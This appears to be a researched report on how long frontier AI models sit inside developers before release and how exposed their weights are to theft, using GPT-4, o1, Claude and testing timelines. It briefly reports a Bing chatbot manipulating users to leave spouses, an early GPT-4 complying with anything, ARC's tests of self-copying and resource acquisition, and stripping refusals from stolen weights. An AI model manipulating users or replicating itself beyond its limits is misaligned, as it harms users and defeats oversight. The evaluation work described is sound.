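# The time between training and public release of frontier AI models, and the risk of theft in it

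## What counts as finishing training, and what counts as release

A newly trained AI model usually spends weeks or months inside its developer's systems before the public can use it. During that time, anyone who copies the model's files can run it without the developer. Neither the end of training nor release has an agreed date, which complicates the questions of how long this wait lasts and whether a longer one makes theft more likely. These questions matter most for frontier models, the ones at or near the highest general capability of their time, because their abilities may exist nowhere else.

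### What training leaves behind

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly to improve the model's output. Afterwards, a developer or a thief can store, move and copy the weights like any other data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. Post-training makes the base model usable. The developer trains it further on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs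 and penalises bad ones. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. This stage takes less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

Pretraining has a fairly clear end date, but post-training does not. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they often keep adjusting a model after its release.

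During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls them snapshots. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and is used in some of the company's tests. Developers therefore rarely have only one file to protect. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model, and for some purposes a helpful-only version would be more useful to a thief than the finished product. OpenAI seems to see the problem the same way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company added encryption and tighter access controls for the model's checkpoints well before the model was ready to sell.

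### The order of events

The next milestone after pretraining is the first usable post-trained version, a checkpoint that can follow instructions and do real tasks. Outsiders almost never learn when a developer reaches it.

The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. In practice, the developer's own staff and software start using the model for real work. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. OpenAI took more steps with GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass evaluations before any internal use, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. "First internal deployment" can therefore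 mean either the day restricted use began or the day wider access did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company can also keep retraining an internal system without keeping to the fixed versions that outside customers demand.

Outside testers usually get access later, during pre-release testing of a model's abilities and safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with AI help and partly checked by hand. The checkpoint that testers see can differ from the released model, because post-training may still be going on.

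A limited release gives chosen outside organisations access to the model. It is hard to distinguish from testing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before the model's release in April 2026, so they were both testing the model and using it. A general release gives access to any member of the public, or to any paying customer. Some models never reach general release, and others reach it within days. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

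The exposure window is the time from the end of training to general release. Here is an invented model, with all its dates in one year:

| Event | Date | Time left until general release |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1 March | 7 months |
| First usable post-trained version | 1 June | 4 months |
| First internal deployment | 1 July | 3 months |
| First access for outside testers | 1 September | 1 month |
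| Limited release | 17 September | 2 weeks |
| General release | 1 October | – |

A critic could truthfully say that the developer held this model back for seven months. An employee might count the three months of using it before anyone else could. Customers who read about the limited release on 17 September waited two weeks for access. If the developer last changed the weights on 10 September, a strict reading of "end of training" gives a gap of three weeks, which is less time than the outside testers had.

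The strict reading is the least useful of these for assessing theft. By 10 September the weights had held nearly all of the model's abilities for months, and the last adjustment did not make them easier to copy. The end of pretraining is the earliest sensible starting point, since by then the developer has done the part that needs the most chips, and a capable thief could attempt the post-training alone. There is also a case for starting at first internal deployment, because the number of people and programs with access to the model is likely to grow then, and it is closer to the date when the model becomes worth stealing for immediate use. Either choice is reasonable, but measuring one model from the end of pretraining and a later model from first internal use would not show that the window has shrunk.

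### Which dates developers publish

Developers announce general releases and usually announce limited ones. They disclose the dates of outside testing inconsistently, and miclchen notes that many models had outside evaluations whose length nobody published. They disclose the date of first internal use even less often. Anthropic gave one for Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's account of Astra's internal deployment describes the steps without dating them. The date training ended is the hardest to find, although OpenAI disclosed it for GPT-4.

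The date when pretraining ended sometimes leaks. On 25 March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report by The Information that Altman had told staff in a memo that pretraining of a model codenamed "Spud" was complete. OpenAI released the model to paid subscribers as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026). That puts at least 29 days between the end of pretraining and release. The gap could be longer, because pretraining may have ended before 25 March.

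The law gives limited help in dating the end of training. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum contents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 3 September 2026 as the day the model came onto the EU market and states that the company collected some of the data "no later than 6 August 2026", but it gives no date for the end of training.

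Those two dates are 28 days apart. If OpenAI did add training data as late as 6 August, some training took place after that day, so the strict window was shorter than 28 days. But pretraining could have ended much earlier, with only post-training data added in the summer. OpenAI's own web crawling for the model stopped in about May, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The summary also covers later releases of the same model, so the August date may not apply to the version released in September.

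A model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, also limits how long the finished weights can have waited before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Training therefore cannot have finished before June, but the exact date is unknown.

EU law does not define when training ends either. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have duties from the start of pretraining through every later change to the model, including changes after it reaches the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The legal meaning of release is also broader than the ordinary one. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" means first availability by any route, and it can include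 a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others. For Astra, the official market date is the day the limited release began, some days before ordinary subscribers were due to get the model. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes a set amount of computation, or after they learn that it will. Regulators can therefore learn of a model well before the public does, but the notice need not reveal when training ends.

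Developers have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep quiet about unreleased models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay that argues for more openness, concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. A thief who does not know that a model exists has less reason to look for it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the time between training and release. Products on the market generate user reports, press coverage and independent research, while internal use, as Kwon and Casper observe, generates none of these, so the public learns only what the company decides to tell it.

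Researchers who compile data on models therefore use the dates they can get. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 models, with a date field for when each model was published, announced or released. Nearly every model has a date, but only 558, or 15 per cent, have a figure for how long training took, and the database has no field for the day training ended. When Epoch AI studied the length of frontier training runs, it found usable estimates for only 38 language models released after 2020, and it had to plot the trend against publication dates.

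In a caveat to its calculation of how long each AI chip design stays in use for frontier training, Epoch AI says there is "often a delay of weeks or months" between the end of training and the public announcement. Epoch AI does not list models to support this, so the remark supports only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate of the delay.

The missing interval also affects comparisons between models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Its table lists release dates, so this gap doesn't include the time a closed model spends in-house before release. If that time is two months, someone who steals the model at the start of it has the model about six months before anyone can download an equivalent.

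### What an intruder can take

News of a "breach" or a "leak" at an AI company can refer to very different losses. The most serious is theft of the model's weights. A thief with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor, limit or stop that use. METR notes that a company can prevent misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from sale, and internal misuse by no longer using it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company holds the weights.

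An intruder may instead use the model through an interface, for example with a stolen password or through a partner's account, without taking the weights. The developer can log what the intruder does and cut off access once it notices, but it can't undo harm already done. Someone with enough access can also save the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the model's ability without theft of the weights.

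An intruder may instead learn that a model exists, how well it scores, when it will be released, or how the developer trained it. This information does not let anyone run the model, but knowledge of the training methods can be very valuable to a rival that has its own chips and data.

### What release changes

When a company releases a model as an online service, the weights stay on the servers that run the service, which the company or its cloud providers control. A thief could take as much after release as before, so general release does not in itself lower the theft rate, which is the chance per unit of time that someone copies the weights. Only an open-weight release removes the reason to steal them, because anyone can then download them.

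General release ends the developer's exclusive hold on the model's abilities. A thief who steals the model before then can use abilities that nobody outside the company has, except perhaps a few chosen partners. Once the model is released, anyone with a subscription can do most of what the thief could do with it. The exclusivity premium is the extra value of having the model before general release.

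That hold does not always end completely. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference between them must lie in the surrounding software. Fable is open to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anyone who copied the weights after the release on 1 September 2026 would not get Fable's extra safeguards, which are on Anthropic's servers, and would have abilities that Anthropic still does not offer to the public.

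## 2019 to March 2023: withheld models and GPT-4's eight months

In 2019, AI developers usually released a language model by publishing its weights, so withholding a model meant keeping its weights private. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to publish the full version's weights, training data or training code. It published a technical paper and a smaller version, about 8 per cent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

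OpenAI said it withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### GPT-2's staged release

The small model had 124 million weights. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November, almost nine months after the announcement. The wait from the end of training was longer, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement when training had ended.

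OpenAI used the time for research on misuse. In May it began sharing the unreleased versions with partners in AI and security, and by August four research organisations were studying the full model, as OpenAI reported in a follow-up post. Researchers working with Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Detection software reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, but OpenAI thought it would need at least 99.9 per cent to be useful. OpenAI wrote that the Cornell result and a similar one from another group had made it more cautious, but it still planned to release the full model within a few months.

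One reason was that other people could already build the same thing. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it cited the ability of "many actors" to train something like the 355-million-weight version as a reason to release it. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Stealing GPT-2 that summer would have saved a thief the cost of a training run but provided nothing unique.

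The research partnerships probably created extra copies of GPT-2 that could be stolen. The University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable GPT-2's text was after the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further on new examples. In 2019, fine-tuning would normally have required having the weights. OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations, but an agreement that binds the partner can't stop an intruder on the partner's network.

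### The first Claude

Anthropic held back its first Claude model for a different reason. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public ones had narrowed. The Claude product launched in March 2023, as NDTV notes, roughly nine to twelve months after Anthropic trained the first version.

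According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He said Anthropic did not release it because it was worried about starting an arms race, and called the decision "very commercially expensive".

This account flatters the company and came almost four years after the events, but the 2023 essay already contains the main facts. The essay also ties the launch to rivals' releases, as one would expect if the company was trying not to speed them up. So there is good evidence that a Claude model existed in 2022 and that Anthropic deliberately kept it private, but weaker evidence that it was ready to sell. Neither statement describes how well the 2022 version worked, and the phrase "first version" suggests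 that customers in 2023 got a later one.

Anthropic kept Claude private for as long as it was well ahead of any public model. This policy had a security drawback, because a stolen copy would have been worth most during that time.

### GPT-4's dates

GPT-4 is the best-documented case of the period because OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the month training ended, August 2022. OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023, which was 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August, or about six and a half to seven and a half months. OpenAI also writes that it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August", so the gap was probably near the top of that range, a little over seven months.

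| Event | Date | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | August 2022 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | August 2022 | 6½ to 7½ months |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, on an older model | 30 November 2022 | 3½ months |
| Microsoft opens the new Bing preview | 7 February 2023 | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's staff run adversarial tests on the launch version | 10 March 2023 | 4 days |
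| OpenAI launches GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |

"Finished training" here almost certainly means the end of pretraining, since post-training went on for months afterwards. If we count from the last change to the weights, as the strict reading does, the documents prove only that the launch version existed four days before release.

When OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, it wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. The current version gives six months. OpenAI must have made the change quickly, because *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), an article from the same month as the system card, quotes the lower figure.

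Eight months can't be the time since the end of training, because GPT-4 was still training eight months before the launch, on 14 July 2022. Whoever wrote the sentence may have counted August to March as eight calendar months, or may have included safety work done during training. A footnote in the revised system card says that some of this work began "even earlier", such as safety tests on earlier checkpoints. This fits the second explanation slightly better, but OpenAI does not explain the correction.

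The six-month figure is easier to reconcile with the dates. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning" GPT-4, meaning repeatedly adjusting the model to follow users' intentions and stay within its rules. Six months before launch was mid-September, which would leave several weeks after training for the first usable version and the first tests. The figure could equally be rounded. OpenAI's later *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) and Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) both give "more than 6 months". A gap of just over seven months between training and release fits all of these figures except the original eight months.

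### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. It eventually engaged more than 50 people from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, healthcare and disinformation research. OpenAI admits that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably shaped what they looked for.

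In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, had people test them, added protections, and tested again. The experts used several versions of the model over these months. One was "GPT-4-early", which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards. Others were forerunners of the version that went on sale, with protections still in development. To compare checkpoints quickly, OpenAI also built automatic tests for categories such as hate speech and self-harm advice.

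Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, describes an early version of GPT-4 in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. Labenz found it "totally amoral" and said it did whatever a user asked, almost never hesitating or refusing. OpenAI later showed Labenz a "safety" version that behaved almost the same way, so the first attempts at safety training do not seem to have worked well.

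The experts found that in tests on weapons proliferation, GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, but its answers often contained errors or were too vague to use. They also found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Given background on a target, it could write convincing phishing emails.

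OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources without human help. The versions ARC tested could not. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both before anyone could judge the released model reliably. ARC called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", in a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). So even after seven months, the tests for this risk had not covered the released model.

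Post-training took place alongside the testing. Human trainers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate those examples. The trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for further training of GPT-4.

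This left GPT-4 still answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. To fix this, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to classify answers according to a written set of rules. The categories included polite refusals, rambling refusals, harmful answers, and safe and useful answers. OpenAI then rewarded the model in training for refusing requests that the company knew to be harmful and for not refusing those it knew to be safe.

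Some of the changes came directly from the experts' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of a request, worded for non-experts, about making a dangerous chemical at home. The early model supplied the steps. OpenAI gathered extra training data on such requests, and the launch version refused. The report also gives an example of the opposite correction. The early model would not tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes, while the launch version warned about smoking and then listed some options.

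OpenAI's headline figures do not show how much GPT-4 improved during these months, because they compare it with GPT-3.5, an older and smaller product. The company reports that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time in one test, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. Measuring the effect of the wait would require the same figures for GPT-4-early. OpenAI instead published pairs of example answers, which it says it picked by hand.

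Post-training did little to improve GPT-4's exam results. The raw and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI wrote that its training on human feedback lowers exam results unless developers work to prevent it. Most of the knowledge that made GPT-4 valuable was therefore already in the weights in August 2022. A thief who copied them that month would have found the model hard to use, because it needed careful prompting even to answer questions. That would have hindered a criminal with no training in the field, but not a rival AI company.

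### Who had GPT-4 before 14 March

OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming before the launch, according to the launch post, which doesn't give a start date. Some outside businesses also had the model. The system card cites conversations with "launch partners" about building applications on GPT-4, and one partner was working with OpenAI on the model's ability to read images. The launch post also refers readers to an analysis of GPT-4's bar exam results by a group that included someone from Casetext, a legal software company, so Casetext had presumably had access for some time.

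Microsoft gave GPT-4 its largest audience before launch. When Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, it said only that Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that everyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4, GeekWire reported.

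Members of the public whom Microsoft let into the preview could therefore use a form of GPT-4 five weeks before its official release. If the preview counts as the release, the window shrinks to between 160 and 190 days, or about five to six months. The preview was limited, so 14 March is still the right date for general release. On that day any paying ChatGPT subscriber could use GPT-4, although developers had to join a waiting list to build products on it. But the exclusivity premium probably began to fall in February, because by then many outsiders had seen roughly what the model could do, even if they didn't know its name.

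### Was GPT-4 ready and held back for safety?

A common account is that GPT-4 was ready in August 2022 and that OpenAI then held it back for safety reasons. OpenAI has encouraged this reading. In April 2023, it wrote that it had waited over six months to deploy the model "in order to better understand its capabilities, benefits, and risks". In the system card, OpenAI also cited its fear that a launch would push other companies into a race and lower safety standards, calling this "one of the reasons" for the months of safety work.

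Because of that fear, OpenAI hired forecasters with good track records and asked them how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI does not say in the system card whether their advice changed the date. It did not delay the launch by six months unless it had originally planned to launch in 2022.

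The counterargument is that the model needed most of this time to become a product. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 safer and easier to use through fine-tuning (Fortune, 2023). John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI, discussed the same period in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to a machine-made summary by TwinMind, Schulman recalled that the first fine-tuned versions were occasionally amazing, but often made things up and were sometimes "unhinged".

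The timing of ChatGPT supports this view. OpenAI used lessons and data from ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, to improve GPT-4, including to reduce its made-up answers. Some of what went into the launch version therefore did not exist until about three and a half months before the release. OpenAI could have released GPT-4 without it, but the model would have been worse.

The Bing preview is evidence for both sides. The chatbot argued with users and, as Fortune (2023) describes, tried to persuade some of them to leave their spouses. If a version of GPT-4 still behaved like this in February, it is hard to believe that a polished one had been ready since August, although some of the faults may have come from Microsoft's customisation of the model. But OpenAI was presumably content to let Microsoft release an early GPT-4 to the public while OpenAI's own safety work was still going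 on, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was holding the model back until it was safe.

Safety work is also hard to separate from product work in this case. OpenAI puts made-up answers first in its list of safety risks, and they were also the main reason a customer might not trust the product. Training GPT-4 to stop refusing harmless requests made it more useful, and OpenAI did this with the same reward system it used to train the model to refuse harmful ones. Lowe's description, "both safer and easier to use", may be accurate.

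OpenAI's documents show that in August 2022 it had a raw model that even expert testers struggled to use, so safety work was not holding back a finished product for the whole eight months. The safety work probably did cause some delay, though. A version that followed instructions existed in 2022, and Labenz was struck by its "raw power". A company that cared only about speed could probably have sold something like it by the end of the year. My best guess is that safety work delayed the release by some weeks or a few months. A precise estimate would require the launch date OpenAI originally planned or a record of what each month's work was for, and OpenAI has published neither. A shortage of chips to run the model may also have contributed, since OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at launch.

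### Theft in OpenAI's documents

For those seven months, OpenAI held a model well ahead of anything the public could use, but its launch documents contain almost nothing about the risk of theft. The system card lists twelve areas of risk, from made-up answers to economic disruption, but theft of the weights is not among them. Its cybersecurity section covers how GPT-4 might help attackers, and its privacy section covers what the model might reveal about individuals.

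OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its technical report, citing both competition and safety. This made the model harder to imitate but did not protect its weights from theft.

In written testimony to the US Senate in June 2023, three months after the launch, Altman stated that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft. Other outsiders got access through an online interface, which kept the weights inside OpenAI. If the same rule applied before the launch, the 50 or more outside testers could use GPT-4 but had no copies of its weights. Microsoft may have held the weights during part of the window.

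Altman also described regular attempts by hired specialists to break into OpenAI's systems, work with cloud providers to protect models in data centres, and controls against employees copying a model out. The testimony gives no start dates for these measures. Some may have protected GPT-4 from August 2022, and others may have begun only after the launch, like the programme of cash rewards for reporting security flaws, which Altman called recent.

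## 2023 to spring 2026: from months to weeks

Most of the evidence on the exposure window for models after GPT-4 is indirect: executives' remarks, leaks, and the dates when outside testers first got access. It suggests that the typical window shrank from about seven months for GPT-4 to roughly one to three months by early 2026. The decline is fairly well supported, but the estimate of one to three months is partly guesswork.

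### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, had not seen this detail anywhere else. He dates the essay to 29 January 2025, which puts the training between late January and late April 2024.

Anthropic released two versions under the same name, one in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October. The gap between training and release depends on which one Amodei meant:

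| Version | If training took place 12 months before the essay | If it took place 9 months before |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | about 5 months | about 2 months |
| October 2024 | about 9 months | about 6 months |

The June version is more likely, because elsewhere in the essay Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which means June 2024. But he also wrote that Sonnet was still ahead of its new Chinese competitor, and the version on sale then was October's. If Anthropic made the October version by giving the June model more post-training, the remark could apply to both. The six to nine months would then not be a true exposure window, because the public had been using a closely related model since June.

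The remark could also describe a training run that lasted three months and ended in late April, which would make the gap about two months. Amodei did not say whether "training" included post-training, but the passage is about the cost of training runs, which at the time was mostly for pretraining, so he more likely meant the end of pretraining. If so, the gap of two to five months can be compared with GPT-4's seven, and is clearly shorter.

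Counting from training supported Amodei's argument in the essay that the Chinese company DeepSeek was further behind American developers than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek's V3 model trailed Sonnet by seven to ten months when measured by training dates, but only about six when measured by release dates. By Amodei's account, DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024 and released it about a month before the essay, so the time between V3's training and release was probably a matter of weeks.

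### o1 and Q*

One estimate for o1, the first model that OpenAI sold as reasoning at length before it answers, is much longer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the press first reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024.

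In November 2023, OpenAI probably had a method and perhaps an early model to demonstrate it. The method uses reinforcement learning to teach an ordinary pretrained model to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI still had to apply the method to a large model and turn the result into a product.

According to OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), outside experts began attacking the models in early August 2024, using snapshots from "different stages of training". METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a newer one on 3 September, nine days before release. The model kept changing after that. A near-final version solved 26.7 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles written for high-school students, and the final version solved 43.0 per cent.

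A version of o1 worth stealing therefore existed for at least six weeks before release, perhaps for several months, but almost certainly not for ten months. An intruder in November 2023 could have learned how to build a model like o1, but could not have copied o1 itself. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were still spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek had by then released R1, four months after o1-preview came out, and Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the method.

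Reasoning models also make the end of pretraining a worse starting point for measuring the time to release. GPT-4 had most of its knowledge by the end of pretraining, but much of o1's value came from later reinforcement learning, so a thief who took only the pretrained model would not have gotten it.

### When outside testers got access

The dates of outside testing are the most regular evidence for this period. The table uses OpenAI's system cards for the first three models and, for the others, miclchen, who quotes the system cards and METR's reports. Besides METR, the testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart (US CAISI), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which tests them for biological risks.

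| Model | Release | Reported access | First access listed here to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR: from 26 August, with testing until 9 September | 17 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR: one earlier checkpoint, for 7 days | about 7 days | OpenAI (2025) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR: 15 days of work on earlier checkpoints | not published | OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* |
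| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR: first checkpoint on 10 July, three weeks of work | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI: from 22 September | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI: from 13 November, for 8 days; US CAISI: one week | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo: first checkpoint on 24 January; US CAISI: one week; UK AISI: 3 working days | 12 days | miclchen |
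| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio: 2 to 9 April | 21 days | miclchen |

All of these periods are far shorter than the time from August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4, to the model's launch. None of the test periods reaches the 20 business days that EU guidance considers appropriate for most such work. But the periods in the table do not decline steadily. METR's time between first access and release was four times as long for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5.

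The models' capabilities may explain part of that difference. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and scored below its existing reasoning models on most tests of dangerous abilities, so OpenAI had less reason to test it at length. As a precaution, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the safeguards it reserves for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer for *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that METR had more access than with earlier models and could do a more meaningful evaluation.

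OpenAI gives 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both figures may describe the same period.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers, who once had months, now had days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

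METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 fit this account well, but they are only loosely comparable with OpenAI's six months on GPT-4. Those six months covered OpenAI's whole programme of safety research and revision, and OpenAI never published how long any one outside tester had GPT-4.

### Why a short test does not prove a short window

Outside testers usually get a model after the developer's own staff have begun to use it. A thief could have taken a capable model on the testers' first day, and quite possibly much earlier, so the window is at least as long as the time from first outside access to release. The exception is if the window is strictly defined as starting at the last change to the weights, since that change may come after outside testing begins.

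It is also only the publicly known minimum. METR's dates for o1-preview give 17 days, but other outsiders had been using versions of o1 since early August, about six weeks before the release. Similarly, OpenAI's outside experts had snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May.

GPT-5.5 is the only recent model with a public clue about an earlier stage. SecureBio began testing it 21 days before release, and according to the leaked memo about "Spud", pretraining had ended at least 29 days before release.

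The testing period can be much shorter than the time between a model's training and its release. According to Thompson (2024), who publishes profiles of AI models, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. METR's 15 days of testing covered about an eighth of that time. The December version was probably not identical to the one released, but OpenAI had a model good enough to announce almost four months before the public could use it.

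Developers decide when outside evaluators can test a model. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a July 2026 Axios article, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks short tests are one result. A developer could use a model internally for six months and still give outsiders only a week at the end to test it.

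The number of days also doesn't show how much testing took place. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, which a large group can fit into a few weeks. A short testing period is more limiting when few people do the work. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. METR could not set a confident upper limit on o1's abilities in the time it had, partly because small changes to the software around the model improved the results substantially.

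No public date sets a maximum for the window of any model in the table, so the estimate of one to three months rests on weaker evidence. GPT-5.5's 29 days suggest the lower end. The pace of releases gives some support for the upper end. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days. If it had held Sonnet 4.5 back for seven months after the model was ready, both newer models would have come out first. Developers can train several models at once, so frequent releases are compatible with long windows, but a model held back for long may be outdated by the time it is released. Buck and Anders, who talk regularly to staff at the leading companies, also believe that developers now release most models fairly soon after training and evaluation.

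### Competition

Buck and Anders attribute the faster releases largely to competition. When OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, it was far enough ahead to delay releasing it. Its lead has since shrunk, and they doubt it could now hold back a leading model for seven months without falling behind. The people who spoke to the Financial Times gave the same reason, and City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

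A finished model loses value before release because rivals catch up and their training costs fall. Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival that trains an equivalent model seven months later pays less than half as much. If the rival also releases first, the original developer has spent more and missed the sales.

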